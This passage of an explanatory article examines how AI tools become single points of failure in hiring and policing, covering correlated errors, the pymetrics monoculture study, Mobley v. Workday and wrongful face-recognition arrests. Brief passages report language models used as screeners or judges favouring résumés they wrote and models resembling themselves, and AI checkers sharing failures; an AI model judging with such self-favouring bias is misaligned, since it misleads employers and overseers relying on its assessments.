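# Avoiding reliance on a single AI system in high-stakes decisions: recruitment, policing and emergency services

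## What makes an AI system a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a part of a system that has no substitute, so if it fails, the whole system fails. The term comes from engineering. In *Single Point of Failure*, the National Emergency Number Association (NENA) uses it for the hardware and software behind American 911 calls. The usual remedy is redundancy, meaning spare components that can take over. For example, one NASA rule requires a space system to tolerate at least one failure without catastrophe, and lets designers choose between similar and dissimilar spares.

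A single point of failure is any part of a decision process whose error or absence alone produces a wrong outcome or stops the service. It can be a person, such as a recruiter working alone, or an AI system (software that derives scores, matches or predictions from patterns in data). Employers use such software to score job applications, police forces to compare a face in a camera image with a database of photographs, and ambulance services to sort emergency calls by urgency. The process also includes forms, databases, thresholds, reviewers and managers, and whether the software is a single point of failure depends on these other parts rather than on its accuracy. For example, a crude keyword filter is not a single point of failure if a recruiter rereads every application it rejects, but even a very accurate model is one if nothing backs it up.

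An AI system can fail even when it works as specified. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, count it as a service failure when a system departs from its specification or when the specification doesn't adequately describe the task. For example, if an employer sets a hiring tool to reward unbroken employment, it will mark down a nurse who took two years off to raise a child, and testing the tool against its specification won't reveal the problem.

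### How a ranking becomes a decision

Software can have more or less control over a decision. A filter removes applications that fail a fixed condition, such as the right to work in the country. A ranking tool puts the rest in order. A recommending system proposes an outcome that a person may accept or refuse, and a deciding system puts the outcome into effect without a person's approval. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, adds that assessing a candidate is a stronger claim than ranking one, because a rank of 300th out of 400 does not show whether that applicant could do the job. The review therefore favours software that recommends only when the evidence separates the candidates, and otherwise asks for a missing fact, shows a tie or passes the case to a person, which is called deferral or abstention.

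These labels describe how a developer designed the software, but a tool that formally only recommends can still be the sole decision-maker in practice. This happens when people almost always follow its output or never check it. For example, if a tool ranks 400 job applications and the recruiter only has time to open the top 40, the other 360 applicants have lost their chance before the recruiter opens the first file, even though no person chose to reject them.

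The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, contacted 37 employers during 2025, according to its page *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment* (ADM stands for automated decision-making). Most of the employers thought the legal rules on automated decisions were unlikely to apply to them, but the ICO concluded that 16 were probably making such decisions.

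*Meaningful human involvement*, another chapter of the same report, describes the mechanism. Employers typically required hiring managers to look at scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand, but managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the low scorers. In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but reads the greens first, opens some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. Some applicants can therefore be rejected without human review even when others in the same hiring round receive it.

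It is uncertain how common this is. *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's full report, is based on voluntary conversations, not an audit, and the regulator chose employers that seemed likely to be using automated tools, so its figure of 16 out of 37 cannot be applied to employers in general. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% automated rejections entirely. Automatic rejection appeared less common in an American survey by the résumé company Enhancv, reported in CFOtech Asia's *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth* (2025). Enhancv asked 25 recruiters about their applicant tracking systems, the databases in which employers store and sort applications, and 92% said that theirs did not automatically reject people over such things as formatting or missing keywords. The sample is small and,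 more importantly, the result is compatible with what the ICO saw, since hundreds of applications can go unopened even when the software rejects nobody.

Managers also miss the tool's mistakes in files they never open. A manager who interviews the top ten candidates learns whether those ten were any good, but nothing about number 200. *Rankers, Rankees, & Rankings* (2022) describes the result as false confidence, because managers see accuracy among the top candidates and assume it further down. A low override rate (the override rate is the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change) is hard to interpret for the same reason. The tool may be right, nobody may have looked, or reviewers may have shown automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence.

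Human review should therefore mean that a person with the information, time and authority to change the outcome examines the case. The ICO similarly asks whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Helping to design the scoring model does not meet that test, because the design work ends long before any particular person applies.

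### Wrong once, wrong many times, or silent

A system that sorts people into two groups can make two kinds of error: false positives, where it picks out someone it shouldn't, and false negatives, where it misses someone it should pick out. When a hiring tool looks for suitable candidates, a false positive gives an unsuitable person an interview, and a false negative means nobody reads a good nurse's application. When police search for a suspect with face recognition, a false positive matches an innocent person, and a false negative misses a suspect whose photograph is in the database. Moving the system's threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. In hiring, the interviewer soon notices an unsuitable candidate, but the employer doesn't find out about the nurse it missed. In policing, a false positive harms the innocent person, who may be arrested.

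Either error can be confined to a single case. For example, a scanner might garble a date, causing the software to read ten years of experience as one year. Someone who looks at the original document can catch this.

The same error can also recur in every similar case. If the software misreads all foreign diplomas, a reviewer who corrects one file leaves the others unchanged, and somebody has to compare outcomes across many files to notice the pattern. The error spreads further when organisations share the software. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) formalises the worry that, if all organisations use one model, its mistake about a person can lead to systemic rejection, in which every organisation the person applied to rejects them. How often this happens in hiring is disputed.

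An AI system can also fail by producing no output. If the software that sorts emergency calls crashes or its supplier withdraws it, staff who have not worked without it for years must decide where to send ambulances. The service therefore needs a fallback, a prepared way of deciding or serving people when the AI system is unavailable, withdrawn or no longer trusted. An outage is easier to notice than a wrong output, because the wrong rejection of a job applicant looks just like a correct one.

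### What a second check is worth

The obvious protection is a second check. Suppose an ambulance service checks the licences of applicants for driving jobs to catch forgeries. Software and a human reviewer each examine every licence, and either can stop an application. The software misses 5% of forgeries and the reviewer misses 10%. If their errors are independent, 5% × 10% = 0.5% of forgeries get past both. Out of 1,000 forgeries, the software misses 50 and the reviewer catches 45 of those, so five get through.

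Independence carries the whole calculation. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two miss rates and r for the correlation between the misses, where zero means that they are unrelated. For two yes-or-no events the covariance is the probability that both happen minus p₁p₂, and the correlation is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)). Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

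With the licence figures, r = 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of about 3.8%, more than seven times the rate under independence.

| Correlation r | Forgeries that get past both, per 1,000 | Caught by the reviewer, of the software's 50 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 12 |
| about 0.69 (the maximum) | 50 | 0 |

The reviewer misses 10% of all forgeries in every row, but which forgeries they miss changes from row to row. At r = 0.5 the reviewer misses about three quarters of the forgeries that the software missed, and a test of the reviewer alone would not reveal this. In the bottom row the reviewer adds nothing. The manager who never opens the red files is in much the same position with respect to wrong rejections, because every good candidate the tool marks red stays rejected.

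A second check is therefore useful only to the extent that it is independent, meaning that it rests on evidence or reasoning that the first system did not supply or shape. A reviewer who sees only the licence is more independent than one who also sees a green tick from the software, and one who telephones the licensing authority is more independent than either. The formula covers only misses, but checks can also wrongly stop honest applicants. If each check wrongly stops 5% of them, and the errors are independent, the two together stop 9.75%.

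Nuclear engineers have worried for decades about this problem, which they call common-cause failure. Several safeguards fail at once because they share a weakness, such as one model, dataset or data centre. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), warns that backup channels in a reactor's digital controls may fail together if they have identical designs, run identical copies of software or depend on shared resources in ways that nobody has identified. The shared defect may disable a safety function or trigger an unneeded action. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* points out that a common cause creates a single point of failure in a system whose designers thought they had built in redundancy. For example, a second server running the same software protects an emergency call centre against a burnt-out power supply but not against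 a fault in the software.

Writing a second version of the software helps less than one would hope, because separately written versions can fail on the same inputs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. In 1984 they ran each program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the 126 or so that their individual failure rates would imply if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Some of the shared faults came from the same gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry or numerical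 analysis, and the group's most experienced real-time programmer made several of the shared mistakes.

Knight and Leveson studied one small program, and they did not conclude that multiple versions are useless, only that such systems may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts. Their finding is still directly relevant to AI systems that check other AI systems. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how several AI agents built on one language model can fail on the same input at the same time, so that their agreement looks like confirmation. Buying from different suppliers may not fully solve this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share vulnerabilities. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which different models'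 errors became more correlated as the models became more capable, and in which a model acting as judge favoured models that resembled it. If that holds up, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

### When the stakes are high

A film recommendation does not need an independent check. UK law sets its threshold at the "significant decision", one that has a legal effect on a person or a similarly significant effect on their circumstances, behaviour or choices. The ICO considers that recruitment decisions are likely to qualify. The test depends on severity, meaning how badly a wrong outcome hurts the person. Three other considerations also matter.

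One factor is whether an error can be reversed. An employer can reconsider a rejected application a week later, though perhaps not after somebody else has started the job. Nobody can give back a night in a cell, or the twenty minutes an ambulance spent going to the wrong call. When harm can't be reversed, someone must check the decision before it is acted on, because an appeal would come too late.

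Scale matters because software applies one rule to everyone, so a badly set threshold affects every applicant, while a biased recruiter affects only the applicants he or she reviews. The stakes also depend on how little the affected person can do to escape or correct the decision. A jobseeker can apply elsewhere, but this helps only if the next employer judges differently, and he or she can contest a score only after learning that it exists. Someone under arrest cannot choose another police force, and a caller with chest pains cannot choose another emergency number. A decision that is severe, hard to reverse, widely repeated and hard to escape is plainly high-stakes, but not all four are required, since a single wrongful arrest is also high-stakes.

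### Compared with what?

Human screening is not a safe alternative either, and a candidate rejected after one recruiter's brief look has not had an independent check. The ICO accepts that recruitment was never free of discrimination and bias, and it credits automated tools with handling large volumes quickly and consistently. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) examines a firm where human recruiters do the first screening and reject 95% of applicants on paperwork alone. It also cites a finding that recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on a résumé, and warns that their rules of thumb may disadvantage qualified people who do not fit the traditional picture of success.

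Relying on different recruiters gives some protection, as defenders of human judgement sometimes point out, because an applicant whom one rejects may be accepted by the next. But recruiters who favour the same universities and unbroken careers will reject the same people, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers made mistakes on the same geometry. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that moving every decision to a single algorithm raises the risk of systemic exclusion at all, and finds that considerations of personal agency count both for and against doing so. Human reviewers can also turn a correct output into a wrong one, so their effect on the final result needs to be tested by experiment.

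A fair comparison looks beyond average accuracy to the whole of each process, the old one with its hurried recruiters and the new one with its software, reviewers and appeals. An employer who replaces a recruiter's 31-second glance with a ranking tool may well reject fewer good candidates by mistake. But those it does reject may have fewer chances to be reconsidered, because every recruiter in the firm now works from the same list.

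## When many employers use the same screening tool

If two employers buy screening software from the same vendor, an applicant rejected by one may also be rejected by the other. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, cite a May 2023 count in which more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. They also obtained records from another vendor, pymetrics, which let them follow the same people from one employer to the next.

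### From a game to a rejection

An employer that uses pymetrics sends applicants to the vendor's website, where they play 12 or 16 short games. The games test traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning, and software converts each person's play into a long list of numbers. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 players who already do the job for that employer from random players in the pymetrics database. The model then gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 becomes "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend", though some employers see three colours or five tiers instead.

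The score therefore measures how closely an applicant's play matches that of the current staff, and the employer influences it mainly by choosing which staff to use. The employer still decides whom to interview, but an average position drew 2,404 applications, and Bommasani and colleagues think a manager is unlikely to look further at any that the models recommended against. These made up 41.8% of applications on average.

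Separate employers' decisions become linked when their screening tools share models, test results or design. 42 models served positions at more than one company, so anyone who applied to two companies using the same model got the same score from both. Employers with different models still used the same test results, because pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache would have that result used by every pymetrics employer they applied to during that time. The models were also similar in design, since 12 of the games were used for every position. These overlaps raise the correlation in the joint-miss formula, so the second employer is less likely to catch the first one's mistake.

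### How a more accurate tool can lead to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared screening tool can lower the average quality of the people hired, even when it is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces and nothing unusual goes wrong. In their model, two firms have one job each and hire in random order. Each firm either asks its own recruiter to rank the candidates or buys a ranking from a shared algorithm, then hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. The recruiters make independent mistakes. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes, but if both firms use it, they get the same ones.

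A small example shows the effect. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Let each wrong pair make a ranking 2 times less likely from a recruiter and 2.2 times less likely from the algorithm, so that the algorithm is slightly more accurate. Working through the six possible rankings gives these figures:

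| | Both firms use recruiters | Both firms use the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking puts the best candidate first | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| Neither firm hires the best candidate | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| Average value of the person each firm hires | 1.241 | 1.239 |

The algorithm identifies the best candidate more often than a recruiter does, but when both firms use it, she is also more likely to end up without a job. If the algorithm ranks her last, both firms reject her, whereas if each firm used its own recruiter, the second would assess her independently.

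Neither firm can fix this alone. If only one firm buys the algorithm, its average rises to 1.282, and if only one firm keeps its recruiter, its average falls to 1.227. Each firm does better by buying the algorithm whatever the other does, but when both buy it, both end up slightly worse off than when they started.

The loss in this example is only about 0.2%. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small, though they can construct cases where the loss is much larger. With three firms and four candidates, the average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under a different assumption about the mistakes, the loss is about 4%. The effect disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, and sharing makes no difference in Plackett–Luce, another standard ranking model. In one simulated case with 15 candidates, a firm did better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate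 independent one.

Later theory suggests that the damage is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Raghavan has also become less worried. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, he and the philosopher Brian Hedden point out that a firm can profit by looking for good candidates whom the shared tool misses. These arguments concern the total value of the people hired and leave out the effect on individual candidates. The candidate at the bottom of the shared list has no job, even if an employer loses only 0.2% and may never notice.

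### What happened to people who applied more than once

The pymetrics records are the best evidence so far on what happens to individual applicants. They run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor could ask the researchers to remove confidential company information but could not veto their findings. About 84% of the applicants applied only once, so researchers can compare outcomes across positions for the remaining 534,000 or so.

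Bommasani and colleagues count a systemic rejection when the models recommend against a person at every position he or she applied to. Some people will have this happen through bad luck alone, so the researchers compare the observed rate with a baseline that treats the decisions as independent. If position j recommends a share sⱼ of its applicants, the chance of rejection by all k positions is then

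(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₖ).

For example, if three positions have recommendation rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, the baseline is the product of their rejection rates, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12%. If more than 12% of applicants are rejected for all three, the same people tend to fail each time.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% failed at all four, and of those who applied to ten, 4% failed at all ten. As a rough guide, if every position rejected half its applicants independently, about 6% would fail at all four and 0.1% at all ten. The study's baseline also assumes independence but is more precise because it uses the actual rate at each position. The observed rate was above this baseline for every number of applications, by far more than chance could explain. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% who failed at all ten were about 21 people.

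To test whether these applicants could have got a recommendation by applying more widely, the researchers asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants with every model that still ran. Human recruiters could not re-judge thousands of old applications, but a model gives the same result each time it scores the same data. The scoring worked for 939 people and 495 models, and every person was recommended by at least 52 of the models.

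No real jobseeker applies for 495 kinds of job, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test. They limited each person to the models that had actually assessed them, plus any model that shared at least one applicant with those. They then drew at random from these models, which averaged 145 per person. People needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gets an applicant into the pool that a recruiter considers, so getting an interview would take more applications.

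### Is the shared vendor the cause?

The excess over the baseline shows that outcomes are correlated, but not that the vendor caused the correlation. Applicants differ in lasting ways, and these differences would produce an excess even if every employer used a different vendor. Suppose four vendors judge applicants independently, and half of all applicants have a 70% chance of passing each screen while the other half have a 30% chance. Each vendor passes 50% of applicants overall, so the baseline for four rejections is about 6%. The true rate is about 12%, the average of 0.3⁴ and 0.7⁴, solely because the applicants differ.

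To try to answer this, Bommasani and colleagues compare the pymetrics data with results from Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021 and recorded which ones led the employer to make contact. In their data, the rate of rejection by every employer closely matches the independence baseline. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single provider.

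This comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and colleagues wrote their résumés to be equally appealing so that they could isolate the effect of attributes such as a name associated with one race. This removed most of the lasting differences that could make real applicants fail repeatedly, so one would expect near-independence under any screening system. The original study also generally did not send an identical résumé to several employers, so Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés as belonging to the same person if they matched on name, age group and several other attributes.

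People who find a job also tend to stop applying, so those who reach ten applications may be unusually hard to place. The simulation avoids this problem by scoring a random sample of applicants, but it doesn't remove the lasting differences between them. A study that sends the same real applicants through several unconnected vendors would settle the matter. Until then, it seems safe to say that shared models and reused test results mechanically cause some of the excess, but nobody knows how much.

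The researchers also acknowledge that they have no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, so they cannot say how many of the people who failed everywhere would have done the job well. They do not know what the employers did with the recommendations either, so they treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. This assumption is plausible with 2,404 applications per position, but less so in small hiring rounds. They cite a study in which recruiters with fewer applications shortlisted candidates from the bottom half of a ranking 18–31% of the time. If recruiters decided independently, even the 18% rate would give someone with ten bad scores an 86% chance of being shortlisted at least once.

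The study also uses "everywhere" in a narrow sense. It counts positions rather than employers and includes only applications that went through pymetrics, so an applicant who failed at all four may have found work at a company that didn't use pymetrics. The results come from game-based tests and may not apply to software that reads résumés, let alone to the language models that many employers now use.

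*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* raises the more basic objection that a shared tool doesn't reduce the number of jobs. With 100 candidates and 90 vacancies, ten people go without work whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety, and monoculture can only change which ten. The baseline for the pymetrics data also keeps each position's rejection rate fixed, so the extra people who got no recommendations are matched by extra recommendations for others.

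This is right about the total number of rejections, but how they are spread still matters if each one does more harm than the last. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that long unemployment damages health and makes later interviews less likely. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will change its ranking as people gain experience, and that different algorithms can also leave the same person jobless year after year. But their reply depends on the algorithm receiving new evidence, and a pymetrics applicant could not replace an old result for 330 days.

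### Disparities that disappear in the total

The same study found racial disparities that did not appear in the vendor's overall figures. American regulators use the "four-fifths rule" as a first test for discrimination. It divides a group's pass rate at a selection step by that of the group with the highest rate, and a ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant counts as adverse impact. Over the whole dataset, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the threshold.

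The picture changed when the researchers applied the test to each position separately, as the American guidelines intend:

| Group | Applications recommended overall | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |

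Almost a third of Black applicants applied to at least one position where screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants. If Black and Asian applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have received a recommendation.

Averaging results across positions can hide racial disparities because one position can offset another. Suppose a model for accountants recommends 60% of white and 30% of Black applicants, and a model for salespeople does the reverse. With equal numbers of applicants, the two together recommend 45% of each group, but the accountant model still recommends Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants. An employer that relies on its vendor's pooled figures, which some audit rules allow, may therefore miss a disparity in its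 own vacancy.

These findings hold up better than the ones on systemic rejection because they don't require an assumption about independence. The researchers also corrected for having tested hundreds of positions, some of which would fail by chance. However, about 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did, so they expect their figures to understate the problem. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it does not prove illegal discrimination. The researchers could not tell whether pymetrics had a fairer model available that would have served the employers equally well.

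### Would a second vendor help?

An employer worried about relying on one tool could buy another from a different company and read every application that either tool recommends. This helps less the more often both tools reject the same good candidates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models that chose among the wrong ones at random would agree a third of the time.

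Models from the same provider or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their providers and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues also found that the effect of these correlations on hiring matched the theoretical predictions about monoculture.

A second vendor may still be worth having, because two tools with correlated errors can each avoid some of the other's mistakes. But having different vendors is poor evidence that the tools are independent, since both may run on the same underlying model. An employer can learn more by running the same past applications through both tools and having a recruiter read a sample of those that both rejected. If the second tool recommends hardly any of the good candidates that the first one missed, the employer is paying for a second tool that adds little.

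Language models may also favour their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tests models as screeners and reports evidence that they can favour résumés they generated themselves over equivalent résumés by people or other models. Applicants who happen to use the same model as the employer then gain an advantage unrelated to the job, and those who write without help are disadvantaged. This would partly even out if employers used many different screeners, but if most use one model, the same applicants gain or lose at all of them. More generally, anyone who finds a weakness in a shared tool can exploit it at every employer that uses it.

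### Varying or randomising the selection

Some critics of monoculture have proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* describes a milder proposal from the philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study, who wants individual firms to add some randomness to their screening so that the same people do not fail everywhere. She argues that people whom every firm screens out could reasonably object to the system if a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than just shift it to someone else.

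Suppose every employer still interviews its top scorers but also has a recruiter read a random 5% of the applications that the tool rejected. A candidate whom the tool rejects at ten employers then has about a 40% chance of having a recruiter read at least one of their applications (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Each employer must draw its own sample, because if the vendor draws once for all its clients, the same people will be left out everywhere. Employers can also use these samples to estimate how many good candidates the tool rejects.

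Hedden and Raghavan object that candidates are not equally deserving. The philosopher John Broome holds that when people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. He extends this to unequal claims, arguing that each person's chance should be proportional to the strength of their claim. Hedden and Raghavan find the extension far from obvious, and think fairness may simply require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. Even if Broome is right, they add, a lottery can be less fair than choosing the stronger candidate. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger one outright comes closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

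They also doubt that human consideration is worth much to somebody who still doesn't get the job, and they reject Creel's claim that a person the software screens out never had a chance. They say that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the championship when the season began. A lottery cannot create vacancies, so each person it helps takes a place from somebody else.

These objections are strongest against lotteries that ignore the scores. They are much weaker near the threshold, where applicants scoring 0.49 and 0.51 may not differ in any way that matters to the job. Choosing between them by lot does the employer almost no harm. Reading a random sample of the rejected files takes some of the recruiter's time but does not require the employer to hire anyone it thinks unsuitable.

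Another approach is to combine many algorithms into an ensemble. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 candidates and several firms that had imperfect information about them. The firms hired the best people when they all used the average of their separate scores, slightly worse people when each used its own score, and clearly worse people when they all used a single ordinary score. An ensemble therefore deals with the loss of accuracy that Kleinberg and Raghavan identified. But it may be too expensive to build, since somebody has to collect all the information that the separate firms would have used. An applicant whom it ranks last also has no better chance at another firm, because all the firms use the same ranking.

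Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously the objection that monoculture can impede learning. If a platform shows recruiters only the candidates who look best today, a good candidate with an unlucky start may never be shown again, leaving the mistake undetected. In their simulations, users who always picked the option with the best record so far were more likely to misidentify the better of two options when they all shared one set of records than when they worked in separate groups. This also supports using the random sample, which gives the employer evidence about people it would otherwise never see.

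### Mobley v. Workday

An American court is considering whether a vendor can be liable for rejections at many employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, and every one rejected him. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* recounts how a rejection that arrived in the middle of a weekend night made him suspect that no person had read his application. He sued Workday in February 2023. His central claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, so he does not have to show that anyone meant to discriminate.

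Workday replied that it only supplies software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be acting as the employers' agent, but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

Her latest substantive ruling, in June 2026, again went mostly against Workday, though it did not decide whether the software discriminated. The company had argued that Californian employment law could not cover people who applied for jobs in other states. Judge Lin disagreed at this stage because the plaintiffs allege that the scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations in California, according to lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that she also let a claim proceed that the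 software penalises gaps in employment, which may reflect illness or disability, and dismissed a claim about Asian Americans on procedural grounds.

The parties now dispute whether the applicants can sue as a group, which depends on how much their experiences had in common. According to Duane Morris's summary of their September motion, the plaintiffs say that Workday applied common screening logic across its customers, so a court can decide once for everyone whether the tools had a discriminatory effect. Workday opposed the motion on 10 November 2026. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports its argument that each customer configures the software differently and makes its own decisions, and that nobody has shown that the tools assessed most of the applications.

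Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes a factual challenge that Workday's filings also make. Of the employers to which the plaintiffs applied, 112 had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, and the plaintiffs reported rejection or silence from both groups. One would expect a difference if the features caused the rejections, but most applications to any large employer end in rejection or silence, so comparing individual accounts would probably miss all but a very large effect. Comparing rejection rates for similar applicants, with and without the features, would be much more informative.

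Workday told ITPro that "our customers maintain full control of their hiring process". That may be formally true, but the software could still have been the sole decision-maker in practice. Applicants' results could also be correlated across employers that configure the software separately, as they were with pymetrics, which trained models for individual employers. Judge Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

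## When police treat a face match as proof

Police use face recognition in two ways. In a retrospective search, they try to identify an unknown offender from a picture, while in live recognition they scan a crowd for people already on a list. The best-documented wrongful arrests began with retrospective searches, where the software supplies a suspect and police may not investigate further.

### From a camera image to an arrest warrant

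Robert Dillon's case in Florida shows how a facial recognition search can lead to an arrest. In November 2023 a man tried to get a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. Police arrested Dillon, who is now suing them. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) sets out his allegations. The officer who responded didn't copy the restaurant's security footage but photographed it on the screen with his phone. The suspect's face in these photographs is blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. An investigator still used them for the probe image, the picture that police feed into the software.

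The software converts the face into a set of measurements, called a template, and compares it with the photographs in a gallery. The gallery in this case belonged to FACES, a system that one county sheriff runs for police across Florida. According to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, when FACES was at its peak in 2021, more than 260 agencies could search its tens of millions of mug shots and driving licence photographs. A search can therefore return someone who has never been in trouble with the police.

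Each comparison produces a similarity score, which measures how alike two pictures are, not the probability that they show the same person. The investigator sees the high-scoring photographs as a list of candidates. The police report gave Dillon's score as 93%. His lawyers say the software had only listed him as a possible match, and that the officer treated this as a near-certain identification.

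The probability that a high-scoring match is the offender depends partly on the size of the gallery. Suppose one stranger in a million looks enough like the offender to get a high score. A gallery of 20 million people then contains about 20 such strangers. If the offender is in the gallery too, 21 people score highly, and without other evidence each has a less than 5% chance of being the offender. If the offender isn't in the gallery, everyone the search returns is innocent, however high their scores.

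An officer therefore needs other evidence, and in Dillon's case there were several places to look. The suspect was collecting food he had ordered in advance, so McDonald's probably had an account name and a payment record. The manager recognised the suspect as a regular customer, while Dillon lived about 300 miles away. Dillon's lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union say in the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the officer checked a database of licence plate readers, found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the county around that date, and left this out of his application for an arrest warrant.

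A judge is supposed to check the officer's evidence before issuing an arrest warrant. The judge must find probable cause, roughly a reasonable ground to believe that the suspect committed the crime, but generally relies on the officer's sworn statement. If the officer leaves out the blurry image and the licence plate search, the judge cannot weigh them. Deputies arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, after his lawyer showed that he had been at work on the day of the crime.

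Police in Cleveland left out even more when they investigated a murder in 2024. The killer's face was not visible on camera, so they ran a face search using footage, taken six days later in a different place, of a man with a similar build, clothing and walk. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that the search returned eight photographs, including two of Qeyeon Tolbert. Detectives obtained a warrant to search his home without telling the judge about the face search or the other people it had returned, and they found a gun there. The trial judge excluded the evidence, but an appeals court reversed that order in September 2025 and sent the case back, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. Even a perfect match would have identified only the man in the later footage, and police would still have needed to show that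 he was the killer.

### Why a line-up does not confirm the match

Police often try to confirm a match with a photo line-up. They show a witness the candidate's photograph among several "fillers", people they know to be innocent, and ask whether the offender is there. A line-up can be useful when police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to appearance, such as a tip about a car. If that suspect is innocent, there is no reason for him to look like the offender, so the witness will probably not pick him.

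A face search removes this protection because the software selected the candidate for looking like the offender, so even an innocent candidate will look familiar to the witness. The ACLU's lawyers, quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, point out a second flaw. Police choose fillers who resemble the candidate, not the offender, so the candidate may well look more like the offender than anyone else on the page.

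This example shows how much evidence is lost, using invented percentages for the witness. A suspect has a 1 in 21 chance of being guilty, like each of the high scorers above, and the witness picks him from the line-up.

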